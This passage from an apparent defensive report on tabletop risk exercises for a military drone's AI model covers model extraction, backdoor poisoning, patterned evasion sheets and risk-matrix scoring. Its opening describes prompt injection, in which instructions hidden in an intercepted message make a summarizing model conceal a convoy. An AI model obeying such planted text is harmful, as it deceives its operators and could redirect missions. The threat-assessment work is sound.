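Language models, which process and produce text, are open to a comparable attack called prompt injection. The attacker hides instructions in text that the model will receive, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. Suppose the unit also used a language model to summarize intercepted messages, and one message contained an instruction to leave out any mention of a convoy. The model receives the operator's request and the message as one sequence of text, and it has no fully reliable way to distinguish the operator's instructions from the text it is summarizing. As with the patterned sheet, the attacker uses an input that the system is meant to accept and doesn't change any parameters. But ordinary words may be enough, so an opposing team can propose the attack without a machine learning specialist. The attack also fits the tabletop's format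 better, because the text normally arrives through a network or a file that the team can name as the access step. The harm depends on what the system allows the model to do. A model that only writes summaries could conceal the convoy, while one that can also send messages or assign tasks to a drone could redirect the mission.

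## Model extraction: copying the model to prepare other attacks

The enemy that designed the patterned sheet had to use a surrogate model and hope that the drone's model had the same weaknesses. The attack would be more likely to work if the surrogate imitated the drone's model. Model extraction is a way to build such a surrogate from the outputs of the drone's model.

### Training a copy on the model's answers

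The attacker doesn't need the parameters or the training data. To copy the drone's model, the attacker would collect aerial images, submit each one, and record the boxes, types and confidence scores that come back. These answers then serve as labels for training a surrogate. The training software tries to minimize

$$\frac{1}{Q}\sum_{i=1}^{Q} L\big(g_\phi(x_i),\, f_\theta(x_i)\big)$$

Here $Q$ is the number of queries, $g_\phi$ is the surrogate with parameters $\phi$, and $f_\theta(x_i)$ is the real model's answer to image $x_i$. The developers trained the real model with the same formula, but with a label $y_i$ assigned by a person in place of the model's answer. The surrogate therefore learns the model's mistakes along with its correct answers. If the drone's model mistakes a certain kind of bus for a launcher, the surrogate will tend to make the same mistake.

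The attacker then submits new images to check how often the two models agree. According to *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026), the surrogate doesn't need the same internal design as the original. An attacker who can make only a few queries can use each one on the image for which the surrogate's output is least certain.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, distinguish a copy's accuracy from its fidelity. An accurate copy performs as well as the original on some task, while a faithful one gives the same answer as the original to every input. A business rival would probably settle for accuracy, but the enemy at Mordor needs fidelity, at least for pictures of launchers, because it wants to know where the drone's model fails.

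### How many answers does a copy take?

A linear model multiplies each of its $n$ inputs by a weight, adds the results, and adds a constant called the bias:

$$f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b$$

An attacker who knows this form has $n + 1$ unknown numbers to find. If every input is zero, the answer is $b$. If $x_1$ is 1 and the rest are zero, the answer is $w_1 + b$, and subtracting $b$ gives $w_1$. Repeating this for each of the other inputs gives all the weights, for a total of $n + 1$ queries. Other inputs work too, as long as each answer adds an equation that the attacker couldn't derive from the others. The answers must be exact, since rounded answers give only approximate weights.

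*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) applies this method to logistic regression, which converts a linear sum into a confidence between 0 and 1. The attacker can reverse that conversion, so $n + 1$ answers are still enough. The researchers trained models on Amazon's prediction service and then attacked them as an outsider would. They copied one with 650 queries in 70 seconds and another with 1,485 queries in 149 seconds. With a different method, they copied two decision trees on the BigML service, using 1,150 and 4,013 queries. All four copies agreed with the originals on every input tested.

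Deep networks are much harder to copy exactly. They pass an input through many layers of units, and in a common design each unit switches on or off depending on the input. The network behaves like a linear model as long as no unit switches, but each switch changes the equations. The attacker therefore has to find the switching points as well as the weights, and there may be hundreds of millions of weights.

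An answer without a confidence score also contains much less information. "Launcher" or "no launcher" shows only which side of a boundary an image lies on. To locate the boundary between two images, the attacker can test the midpoint and keep halving the interval. Twenty queries narrow the position to about a millionth of the original distance, because $2^{20}$ is about a million, but the attacker still learns only one number. When Tramèr and colleagues attacked models without using confidence scores, some of their attacks needed up to 100 times as many queries. For several types of model, the copies still gave the same answer as the original on more than 99 percent of possible inputs, so hiding the scores slows an attacker down but doesn't fully protect the model.

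Researchers have since extended label-only attacks to deeper networks. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024) gave the first method whose running time grows only moderately with the size of the network. An earlier demonstration had handled at most four units. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) pointed out that some units almost never switch, and that observing them switch becomes exponentially harder as the network gets deeper. It proposed recovering the missing weights from later layers instead.

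*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) reports a complete label-only attack on networks trained to classify small pictures of digits and clothing. The networks had four or six hidden layers of 16 units, and the copies agreed with them on over 98 percent of 100,000 random inputs. For pictures of 28 by 28 pixels, a network of that size has about 14,000 parameters. The attacker must also know the network's layout and be able to submit any numbers as input, including ones that no camera would produce. If the drone's model has 100 million parameters (an illustrative figure), exact recovery from labels alone is not yet a realistic threat to it.

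Attackers have recovered parts of much larger models. The last layer of a language model turns a few thousand internal values into a score for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. These scores can vary independently in only as many ways as there are internal values, so after enough queries, every new list of scores is a combination of earlier ones. The point at which this happens reveals the width of the layer. Carlini and colleagues recovered the last layer of two OpenAI models for less than $20, up to a transformation that doesn't affect the answers. They estimated that recovering the same layer of gpt-3.5-turbo would cost less than $2,000. This layer was only a small part of each model, and OpenAI and Google have since changed their interfaces to make the attack harder.

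An enemy that only wants to design a better patterned sheet doesn't need the model's exact parameters. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) compares attacks that try to imitate a language model using at most 1,000 queries. One expands three starting questions into 498 template-based queries and 499 follow-ups. Several adjust an existing model to match the collected answers, which is probably why attacks with so few queries are worth studying.

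### Distillation as large-scale copying

AI companies often train one model on another's answers, a practice called distillation. It works like extraction but is legitimate when the original model's owner allows it.

In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American AI models without permission. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens (words or word fragments) from the models since at least late 2024, through millions of requests and probably with the Chinese government's awareness. It describes companies getting around regional blocks through intermediaries, sharing premium subscriptions among developers, and switching to another route whenever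 a provider blocked one.

Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning called the accusations unfounded and attributed China's progress to self-reliance (*China slams US allegations on AI distillation*, China Daily, 2026). The commerce ministry called distillation a common and neutral technique, said some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures (*China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, Xinhua, 2026). *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (Stan, 2026) noted that the foreign ministry had not answered the allegations against individual companies.

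The advisory lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic didn't release that model until September 2025. Still, both governments treat distillation as common practice and disagree mainly about whether these companies did anything wrong.

The account of how the companies allegedly gained access is the most useful part for an opposing team. If it is accurate, blocking foreign users would not be enough to protect a contractor's test interface. The case is less useful for judging how closely a copy can match the original, because the companies allegedly wanted useful abilities such as writing software, rather than a copy that fails in the same places.

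### Routes to a weapon's model

A drone in flight is a poor target for extraction. The enemy at Mordor can park any vehicle under the camera, but the boxes and scores go to the unit's ground system. At best, the enemy might guess from the drone's path that something had caught the operator's attention, which would give it a few unreliable yes-or-no answers a day.

A contractor's test interface is much more promising for an attacker. Suppose the drone's developers let testers upload images to a website that returns boxes, types and scores (all details are illustrative). At two images a second, someone with a stolen password could submit 20,000 images in less than three hours, or spread them over two weeks to resemble ordinary testing. The US agencies advise AI companies to watch for unusual usage and to subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers. A contractor could watch for unusual usage,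 but altered answers would ruin the tests of any legitimate user it suspected by mistake.

The enemy can also start from a shared base model, here the university's network, and from the public part of the training images. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) explains that pretrained models and data similar to the target's make extraction faster. How much this helps depends on what the developers changed. If they kept the university's network as it was and trained only a final linear layer that turns 2,048 internal values into one score, the enemy could compute those values on its own copy. It could then work out the final layer from the exact scores for 2,049 suitable images. If the developers adjusted the whole network, this shortcut wouldn't work, but the enemy would still have a good starting point for a surrogate. A program office that builds on a commercial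 model should also ask how much its developers changed, because the enemy may be able to buy access to the same model.

Captured hardware may make queries unnecessary. If the model's file is unencrypted, the enemy can copy it, which is theft rather than extraction. Encryption protects the stored file, but the drone has to decrypt the model to use it, and while running it, the processor gives off faint electromagnetic signals that depend on the numbers it is handling.

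In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) recovered parameters from such signals on two Nvidia Jetson computers, small devices for running AI outside data centers. Collecting and aligning the measurements took 11 or 12 days on the older device and two days on the newer one. The researchers could then recover one weight every five or six minutes. At five minutes each, 100 million weights would take about 950 years on one machine, or almost a year on 1,000 machines in parallel. The researchers consider models of moderate size well within reach of an attacker with ample resources.

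Their attack assumes that the attacker knows the network's design, but an attacker may be able to find that out. Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024), in *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU*, could easily tell 15 popular designs apart by the signals from the older device. The design alone can be useful. *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (2021) reports recovering a network's structure from a processor's magnetic signals and using it to prepare attacks that transferred to the original network.

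None of these experiments involved a real weapon. When the US military research agency DARPA announced its SABER program, it named model stealing as a weakness of military AI, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *How vulnerable is battlefield artificial intelligence (AI) to cyber and electronic warfare* (2025). DARPA officials warned at the time that there was no way to assess deployed systems for such weaknesses. Tabletop participants therefore have to judge from laboratory results and from what the engineers know about the drone.

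### Rows M8A1V1 and M8A1V2

The opposing team classifies extraction under mission 8 (exfiltrate) and proposes two variants, one through the contractor's interface and one through a captured drone. The USSS-A rules forbid the attackers from shooting at the unit's drones, so the second variant begins with a drone of the same type that another unit lost in an accident. The analysts again leave out the scores.

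| Column | M8A1V1 (test interface) | M8A1V2 (captured drone) |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Build a close copy of the drone's model | Same |
| Access | Steal a tester's password (M1A2V1) | Recover the lost drone (M1A3V1) |
| Method | Submit 20,000 images over two weeks and train a surrogate on the answers | Copy the stored file, measure the processor's signals or feed the drone images |
| Assumptions | The interface returns scores; nobody questions the extra use; the unit will fly a similar model | The computer survives the crash; the drone doesn't erase its model; the enemy can get it running |
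| Time in the mission | Five months earlier | One week earlier; the copy is ready months afterwards |
| Result for the system | None; the model works normally | None for the unit's drones |
| Operational impact | None from the theft itself; the enemy may use the copy at Mordor | None at Mordor; later missions may suffer |
| Defenses in place | Password; a usage log that nobody reviews | Encryption of the stored model |
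| Recommendation | Test how much one account can submit before anyone reacts | Find out what someone holding a drone could recover |

The usual questions about access work well for both variants. Participants can ask who has an account on the interface, whether the interface limits the number of images, and how long the logs are kept. The Department of War's list for the operational team already includes anti-tamper specialists, who protect equipment that falls into enemy hands. The contractor's test manager should also attend, or at least answer questions beforehand.

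Network defenders may be less helpful against model extraction than against other kinds of data theft. They might notice someone copying a large file, but in M8A1V1 the model's file never leaves the contractor. The enemy receives only boxes and scores, which the interface is supposed to send.

Mission impact is harder to discuss because an operator who hears that somebody has copied the model will reasonably answer that the drones still fly and the launcher still gets a box. In M8A1V2, the unit could complete its 24 hours over Mordor without a problem and, half a year later, face a sheet designed using the copy.

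### Linking the theft to its later use

The Department of War recognizes in its guide that an enemy can use stolen data in other attacks, and that the effects may reach systems outside the exercise. But attacks are combined only in the vignettes for the final briefings, which is too late for extraction. By then the analysts have chosen their recommendations, and most of the operators and engineers have left. If extraction looked harmless on its own, the program may already have accepted the risk, and the leader has little reason to pick it for a vignette.

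The link also affects the evasion attack, because a sheet designed on a close copy would be more likely to fool the drone's model than the one in M5A1V1, which relies on public materials. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) explains that preparing an attack on a surrogate takes no queries to the target, so the enemy could also perfect the sheet in private. Once the enemy has its copy, the contractor has no further chance to notice the preparation.

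The opposing team should therefore add the improved sheet as a separate variant, M5A1V3, and present it right after the extraction attack. This follows the guide's rule against presenting several effects at once, because each attack still gets its own discussion. The two discussions would take up to 40 minutes.

To record the link, the data analyst can add two columns to the analysis table, "depends on" and "enables", and fill them in during the exercise.

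| Row | Depends on | Enables |
|---|---|---|
| M8A1V1: copy through the test interface | M1A2V1 | M5A1V3 |
| M8A1V2: copy from a captured drone | M1A3V1 | M5A1V3, on later missions |
| M5A1V1: sheet designed with public materials | None | None |
| M5A1V3: sheet designed on the copy | M8A1V1 or M8A1V2 | None |

These links fit the existing method because analysts may already consider an access row when they score an effect. The last row joins the two routes with "or", so securing the test interface would not stop an enemy that has a captured drone. Even if the program closed both routes, the enemy could still fall back on M5A1V1, so the benefit of protecting the model would be only the difference in risk between the two sheets.

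The columns are also useful after the exercise. If the contractor discovers the stolen password, it may treat the theft as a minor breach because no files are missing. With the link on record, the program would know to warn the unit, which could again assign a second person to watch the video. The program could also retrain the model, although a new version trained on the same images might still have many of the same weaknesses.

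## Scoring likelihood and mission impact

The rows for poisoning, evasion and extraction still need likelihood and mission impact scores, which determine their place on the risk matrix. The Department of War's guide includes a sample scale for each score, both labeled notional. Programs may write their own scales, and a program with an onboard AI model will probably have to.

### The two sample scales

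The sample impact scale has three columns, for delay, lost function and lost data.

| Score | Meaning | Delay to the mission | System performance | Data lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Not mission capable | More than 2.5 hours | Severe or total loss of function | Classified |
| 4 | Not to partially mission capable | More than 1 hour, less than 2.5 | Major loss of function | Controlled unclassified information or new technology |
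| 3 | Partially mission capable | More than 30 minutes, less than 1 hour | Partial loss of function | Controlled unclassified information |
| 2 | Partially to fully mission capable | More than 5 minutes, less than 30 | Marginal effect | Publicly accessible information |
| 1 | Fully mission capable | Less than 5 minutes | No effect | None |

Controlled unclassified information is government information that isn't secret but still needs protection. A team could score its loss as a 3 or a 4 on the sample scale, and a delay of exactly one hour fits neither row. A program that adopts the sample should resolve these ambiguities before the exercise. The Department of War also warns that the longer the operational team waits to settle its scale, the more likely it is to inflate or deflate the scores to match what it already believes about the system.

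The sample likelihood scale combines an attack's cost to the attacker and its chance of success into one number. Analysts may then raise or lower the number to reflect defenses that came up in the discussion or the access an attack requires, for example when it would work easily but only from inside a locked room. The score leaves out the enemy's intentions unless intelligence specialists take part in the analysis. A 5 therefore means that an attack would cost the enemy little and would probably succeed, whether or not anyone is likely to try it.

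A drone program might combine the two criteria as follows. The wording and numbers are illustrative, like all the scores for the drone below.

| Cost to the attacker | Chance of success under 20% | 20 to 60% | Over 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low: a few people with public tools, under a month | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Moderate: a skilled team, up to a year | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| High: rare equipment or more than a year | 1 | 2 | 3 |

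An attack that takes few resources but will probably fail and one that takes many but will probably work both score 3 here. They call for different defenses, so the analysis table should show the ratings for resources and chance of success next to the combined score.

### Placing attacks on the risk matrix

The data analyst plots each attack's identifier on a five-by-five grid, with mission impact on the horizontal axis and likelihood on the vertical axis. The attacks with the highest likelihood and impact appear in the top right corner. The Department of War takes the grid from a NIST guide to risk assessment and adds colors. Each group of attacks, such as those that serve the same opposing mission, has its own grid.

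The matrix doesn't show the assumptions behind a score. In the department's example, attack M2A1V1 would leave the system unable to perform its mission and is likely to work, provided the attacker already has a presence on the network. The attack's position in the matrix is partly a result of the participants skipping the step of getting that presence, which may be the hardest part.

### When the model is confidently wrong

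The sample impact scale works well for a severed radio link or a grounded drone, but it understates the poisoning attack M4A1V1, in which the drone's model ignores a launcher with a white triangle on its roof and nobody notices for 24 hours. Every flight leaves on time, so the delay score is 1. The model runs normally and finds other vehicles, so the performance score is arguably also 1. No data leaves the system. On a literal reading, the unit is fully mission capable, even though it failed to report the launcher it was there to find.

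A team could stretch the scale by calling the missed launcher a partial or major loss of function. But the sample gives no basis for choosing between them, because the model has lost very little of its function overall and all of it for the one vehicle that matters. The team could also count the delay to the warning instead of the delay to the flights. This works for M4A1V2, in which allied troops report the launcher an hour after it arrives, but it fits less well when the warning never comes.

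The guide calls for the operational team to provide specific parameters that indicate mission failure, so none of this is a flaw in the method itself. The team needs to find such parameters for a model's mistakes. For example, if the convoy stays at Mordor for 90 minutes and allied forces can act on a warning only during that time, the program could add three columns to its impact scale.

| Score | Missed targets: chance that the unit finds the launcher before the convoy leaves | False targets: share of the operator's time spent on false alerts | Operator trust: response to the next alert |
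|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Under 50% | 50% or more | Ignores it or has turned alerts off |
| 4 | 50% to under 75% | 30% to under 50% | Usually dismisses it |
| 3 | 75% to under 90% | 15% to under 30% | Checks it only if something else supports it |
| 2 | 90% to under 98% | 5% to under 15% | Checks it after a delay |
| 1 | 98% or more | Under 5% | Checks it immediately |

The program also needs a rule for attacks that score differently in different columns. The simplest rule is to take the highest score, and the examples below use it.

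The column for false targets covers attacks such as the patterned decoys, which the opposing team could enter as M5A2V1. If the decoys cause 12 false alerts an hour and the operator needs two minutes to dismiss each one, the operator loses 24 minutes an hour, or 40 percent of the time. That loss scores a 4, even if the model also finds every real launcher.

Trust needs its own column because damage to it can outlast the attack. An operator who has dismissed 12 false alerts may also dismiss a real thirteenth, and may still be dismissing alerts on the next mission, after the decoys have gone. Too much trust is also harmful, because an operator who trusts the system fully, as the sample scenario assumes, will rarely search the video for launchers that the system hasn't boxed. The scale counts overtrust in the first column because overtrust lowers the chance that the unit finds the launcher.

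Participants will often be guessing at these percentages, and some will object to that. But calling the impact "major" also involves a guess about how often the launcher would go unnoticed, and a vague scale hides that guess. If the percentage is written down, an engineer can dispute it.

### One sheet, six looks

The patterned sheet, M5A1V1, shows how much an impact score can depend on one assumption. Suppose the circling drone gets a clear view of the launcher every 15 minutes, for six passes before the convoy leaves, and the operator notices only launchers with a box. The model normally detects the launcher on 90 percent of passes, and the sheet lowers this to 40 percent.

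If each pass is independent of the others, the attack works only if the model misses the launcher six times in a row. The chance that it finds the launcher at least once is

$$1 - (1 - 0.40)^6 = 1 - 0.6^6 \approx 0.95$$

The impact score is therefore 2. When the model does find the launcher, it takes an average of about 18 minutes after the convoy arrives, which also scores a 2 in the sample scale's delay column.

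But the passes may not be independent, because they involve the same model, the same sheet and the same launcher. There may be a 60 percent chance that the pattern defeats the model on all six passes and a 40 percent chance that it fails on all six. The extra passes would then add nothing, the chance of finding the launcher would stay at 0.40, and the same attack would now score 5.

The truth is probably somewhere between these extremes, because the angle and light change from pass to pass while the pattern doesn't. If the participants think either assumption equally plausible, they can average the two results:

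$$0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.40 \approx 0.68$$

That gives a score of 4. The average is closer to the bad case than some participants might expect, because the scale's upper bands are narrow. The score also depends on how many launchers the operator would spot without a box. If the operator would spot 30 percent of them, the worst-case chance rises from 0.40 to 0.58, and the score falls from 5 to 4.

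Analysts should repeat the calculation without the attack. If the passes are independent, an uncovered launcher almost never escapes, so the sheet raises the score from 1 to 2. If all passes fail together, the unit misses even an uncovered launcher 10 percent of the time, which already scores a 2. The sheet then raises the score from 2 to 5, and the program should worry about more than better enemy camouflage discipline.

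Analysts can enter both results for M5A1V1, but they should avoid counting the same uncertainty in both scores. The likelihood score covers how likely the sheet is to lower detection to 40 percent, and the impact score covers what happens to the mission if it does.

A skilled team might need two months to design, print and test the sheet, which is a moderate effort. The chance of success is low without a copy of the drone's model. Published attacks mostly failed against commercial cars, and printed patches failed completely in one of the aerial tests. These experiments differ from the attack at Mordor, but they justify putting the chance under 20 percent. The likelihood score is 2.

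The plain tarpaulin, M5A1V2, costs almost nothing. A random roof pattern caused much of the drop in detection in Woo and Lee's digital experiment, so a chance of 20 to 60 percent seems defensible. The tarpaulin scores 4 for likelihood, two points more than the sophisticated attack. If it lowers detection as much as the sheet does, its impact is the same.

### A chain of steps for poisoning

The poisoning attack has an impact score of 5 in M4A1V1, where the assumption is that nobody notices the launcher and so the mission fails. In M4A1V2, the report arrives after an hour, leaving 30 minutes to act. A one-hour delay falls in the gap between scores of 3 and 4, and the operational team might choose 4 because so little time remains.

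Likelihood is harder because several things have to go right for the enemy. Suppose that an enemy who tries has a 0.2 chance of recruiting a labeler at the contractor. If that succeeds, there is a 0.5 chance that the altered images pass the developers' checks and the model learns the backdoor. If the model has learned it, there is a 0.8 chance that the painted triangle sets it off when the drone flies over. The chance that the whole attack works is

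$$0.2 \times 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.08$$

With a likelihood of 8 percent and a moderate mission impact, the attack scores 2. If the control team lets the enemy start with a labeler already in place, the likelihood rises to 40 percent (0.5 × 0.8) and the score to 3. The analysts should record which starting assumption they used, particularly if they compare the attack with others that also assume access.

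Rating each step from 1 to 5 and multiplying the scores doesn't work, because the scores are ordinal, which means they rank the steps but don't measure how far apart they are. A step scored 4 is more likely than one scored 2, but it need not be twice as likely. For example, a 2 might mean a chance of 5 to 20 percent, a 3 might mean 20 to 50 percent, and a 5 might mean over 80 percent.

| Attack | Scores of its two steps | Product of scores | Actual chances | Product of chances |
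|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 and 3 | 9 | 0.45 and 0.45 | 0.20 |
| B | 2 and 5 | 10 | 0.10 and 0.90 | 0.09 |

Attack B has the higher product of scores but less than half the chance of success. Longer attacks make the problem worse, because adding a step with a score of 3 triples the product even though every extra step that could fail makes the attack less likely to work. The same objection applies to the common practice of multiplying likelihood and impact scores to get a single risk score.

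Multiplying probabilities gives a meaningful result only if the probabilities themselves are meaningful. *Predicting Cyber Attack Probability using Probabilistic Attack Trees* (Bryant, 2025) shows how a program might estimate them for a hypothetical drone. An attack tree starts with a loss at the top and branches downward into the steps that could cause it. If an attacker needs every branch, the analyst multiplies the branches' probabilities. If any one branch is enough, the analyst calculates the chance that at least one succeeds, as in the calculation for six passes. That step also assumes that the branches are independent.

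Bryant looks for historical data before asking experts. For insiders, he starts with a study that found 83 confirmed cases of people leaking information between 1985 and 2017. Given the size of the military and its civilian workforce, he puts the chance that a particular person is such an insider at about one in a million. He then assumes that nine out of ten are never caught, which raises the figure to one in 100,000. For a system with 200 operators, the chance that one of them is such an insider is 0.002.

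If the drone program's contractor had 40 labelers, the same reasoning would give 0.0004, or one five-hundredth of the 0.2 used above. That figure is the chance that a spy is already on the staff, while the 0.2 is the chance that an enemy who tries to recruit a labeler will succeed. The 0.2 fits the tabletop's likelihood score better because the score leaves out whether the enemy tries. Bryant's data also come from government personnel, who may be harder to recruit than the staff of a labeling company. Unless the analysts record which probability they estimated, nobody will later be able to tell why one team scored the attack so much higher than another.

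### What is a stolen model worth?

A few people with public tools could copy the drone's model through the contractor's test interface (M8A1V1) in under a month. If the chance of getting a useful copy is 50 percent, the likelihood score is 4.

This attack clearly fits the data loss column of the sample impact scale, where it would score 4 if the program treats the model as new technology and 5 if the model is classified. A score that high would get a contractor's attention. But the score would be the same if the enemy never used the copy, and it would rank the theft above many attacks that actually disrupt the mission. It also depends on how someone decided to classify the model, which may have little to do with how useful a copy would be. The boxes and confidence scores that the enemy collected might not be classified, even if the model's file is.

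Alternatively, the analysts can treat extraction as a step toward evasion, much like an access or pivot attack, and leave its mission impact blank. Its effect then appears in M5A1V3, the sheet designed on the copy. Suppose that such a sheet has a 50 percent chance of fooling the real model. Counting the theft, the whole attack has a chance of

$$0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$$

At a moderate cost, this gives a likelihood score of 3, compared with 2 for the sheet designed with public materials. The theft therefore adds one point to the likelihood score on another row. This describes the harm at Mordor more accurately, but it also has a weakness, because the theft drops out of the matrix if the opposing team never presents M5A1V3.

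The program should probably use the second approach for the mission's risk matrix and report the data loss separately. Adding both to the same matrix would count one theft twice. The separate report is particularly useful for the captured drone in M8A1V2, because the copy isn't ready until months after the mission and no row about Mordor can show the harm it causes.

The table brings the scores together.

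| Attack | Likelihood | Mission impact | Judgment that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| M4A1V1: poisoning, nobody notices | 2, or 3 with a labeler in place | 5 | Whether to assume access |
| M4A1V2: poisoning, report after an hour | 2, or 3 with a labeler in place | 4 | Whether 30 minutes is enough time to act |
| M5A1V1: sheet designed with public materials | 2 | 2 or 5 | Whether all passes fail together |
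| M5A1V2: plain tarpaulin | 4 | 2 or 5 | Whether it works as well as a pattern |
| M5A1V3: sheet designed on a copy | 3 | 2 or 5 | How closely the copy matches the model |
| M5A2V1: patterned decoys | 2 | 4 | How long the operator needs for each alert |
| M8A1V1: copy through the test interface | 4 | None at Mordor; at least 4 as data loss | Whether anyone uses the copy |
| M8A1V2: copy from a captured drone | 2 | None at Mordor; at least 4 as data loss | Which later missions to include |

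The tarpaulin is the worst attack on the list under the pessimistic assumption about repeated passes, ahead of every attack that requires machine learning, but poisoning is more serious under the optimistic assumption. The ranking depends on a property of the model that none of the teams could have determined by discussion.

### Problems with the matrix

Anthony Cox published a mathematical critique of risk matrices in 2008, and *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) credits him with starting a revolt against them that scientists, engineers and managers have since joined. Among other problems, he argued that a matrix can put very different risks in the same cell (poor resolution) and can rank the smaller of two risks higher.

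Suppose a likelihood score of 3 means a chance of 20 to 50 percent, and the impact score rises from 3 to 4 at the loss of half the mission. One attack has a 48 percent chance of causing the loss of 48 percent of the mission, and another has a 22 percent chance of causing the loss of 52 percent. Multiplying chance by loss gives an expected loss of 23 percent for the first attack and 11 percent for the second. Yet the second attack ranks higher on the matrix, because both score 3 for likelihood and the second scores 4 for impact.

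Such errors become more common when the likelier risks tend to be the less harmful ones. According to the blog Eight to Late (2009), Cox found that a matrix can then do worse than ranking the risks at random. The blog adds that this relationship between likelihood and harm is quite common in practice. It could easily occur in a tabletop exercise, where easy nuisance attacks appear on the same grid as elaborate, devastating ones.

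People's tendency to avoid the ends of a scale reduces the resolution further. JPT's *Risk management*, which examined 30 papers that promote risk matrices and show them in use, lists this "centering bias" among the matrices' known deficiencies. If participants never give a 1 or a 5, only 9 of the grid's 25 cells are used, and many of the 36 attacks will share a cell.

Cox's argument is strongest against programs that use the matrix to decide exactly how to divide a budget. A tabletop only has to pick out the attacks that deserve testing or further study. An attack that belongs in the top right corner will probably get there even if the scores are rough. Rough scores are a bigger problem in the middle of the grid, where a one-point difference may not reflect a real difference in risk but can still determine whether a program tests an attack or accepts the risk.

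### Would another team give the same scores?

A written scale may not ensure a consistent and repeatable assessment, although the Department of War says it does. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, from the European Food Safety Authority, says that matrices give an assessment structure, which should make it more consistent. But it also cites work by Bull and Watt, who found in 2013 that different people evaluated risk matrices in vastly different ways. To address this, the authority recommends defining each level unambiguously, preferably with numbers.

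The best evidence on cyber scoring concerns the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. An evaluator picks a value for each of eight properties, such as whether an attacker can exploit the flaw over a network, and a formula turns these values into the score. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, asked 196 people who use the system at work to evaluate four flaws each.

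The evaluators often disagreed about basic facts. A Chrome browser flaw let a malicious web page run code on the user's computer. About 70 percent of evaluators called this a network attack and 30 percent a local one. For a flaw exploitable through a malicious PDF file, about 60 percent chose local and 40 percent network. On a measure of agreement where 1 is the maximum, the two cases scored 0.33 and 0.21, both classed as poor by the researchers. The evaluators knew what the flaws did but disagreed about whether a file that arrives over the network and does its damage locally counts as a network attack. Tabletop participants might disagree in a similar way about whether a patterned sheet involves access.

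Nine months later, 59 of the evaluators rated the same weaknesses again, and 68 percent of them changed at least one severity rating. Wunder and colleagues linked the errors more closely to badly defined properties than to inexperience, which suggests that a clearer scale would help more than using evaluators with more experience.

The study may exaggerate the problem, because the researchers deliberately chose properties and types of flaw that experts had described as contentious. It also tested people working alone, while analysts in a tabletop can question one another. On the other hand, CVSS comes with a detailed specification, a user guide and worked examples, whereas a program's new column for operator trust would have only a few words in each cell. Of the evaluators surveyed, 85 percent considered CVSS inconsistent, but 80 percent still found it useful.

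The guide names CVSS as an alternative to the risk matrix, but CVSS is a poor substitute in a tabletop exercise because the organization that maintains it stresses that it measures severity rather than risk. A CVSS score also doesn't indicate whether a convoy will leave before the operator spots it.

The Department of War largely accepts that the scores are subjective. It acknowledges that likelihood scores depend heavily on the opposing team's expertise and on incomplete intelligence, and advises programs to test the areas of greatest concern to get a more accurate figure. Such tests will expose scores that are too high, but may miss attacks that were scored too low, because the scores help determine what the program tests.

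### Getting better numbers from the same people

A program can reduce these problems without giving up the matrix, for example by asking experts for ranges instead of single figures. Bryant prefers a range with a 90 percent chance of containing the true value, such as 1 to 15 percent rather than 7 percent. Untrained experts usually make their ranges too narrow. According to Bryant, training that checks people's estimates against known answers can teach about 85 percent of them to give 90 percent ranges that are right about 90 percent of the time.

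For the poisoning attack, the opposing team might give these ranges:

| Step | Low | Single estimate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruit a labeler | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Pass the checks and plant the backdoor | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Set it off from the air | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Whole attack | 0.006 | 0.08 | 0.25 |

Multiplying all the low values together and all the high values together exaggerates the uncertainty, since the team is unlikely to be wrong in the same direction every time. Bryant recommends a simulation that draws a value from each range thousands of times and collects the results. Even in the exaggerated range, where the highest result is about 40 times the lowest, the likelihood score only moves between 2 and 3 on the drone program's scale, so the team can stop arguing about it. The impact score for the patterned sheet runs from 2 to 5, so further work on the repeated passes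 would be more useful than further debate about the labeler.

Testing can also show whether numerical estimates were accurate. If a team predicts a 7 percent chance of success for each of many attacks and half of them work in testing, its estimates were far too low. Test results can't prove a rating of "moderate" wrong in this way. Bryant acknowledges that attack trees still need validation on real, complex systems, and his example contains no attacks on an AI model. Experts on such attacks have much less experience to draw on, so their estimates should have wide ranges.

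Bryant also describes a way to get more consistent estimates from experts. Analysts ask them to judge combinations of a few factors, such as the attacker's goal and how well a component resists attack, rather than each attack as a whole. The analysts then fit a simple formula to the answers. Research has generally found that such formulas outperform the direct judgments of the experts who supplied the data. But the number of questions grows quickly with the number of factors. Bryant's final survey had 45 questions, and an earlier version with more factors would have needed 720. The method is therefore more practical for a component that many programs share than for one unusual model.

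Analysts should record assumptions next to the score rather than in a separate document. For M5A1V1, the entry might read "impact 5 if all passes fail together; 2 if they are independent; operator relies on alerts." Testers can then see what to measure, and participants in the next tabletop can change one assumption without starting again.

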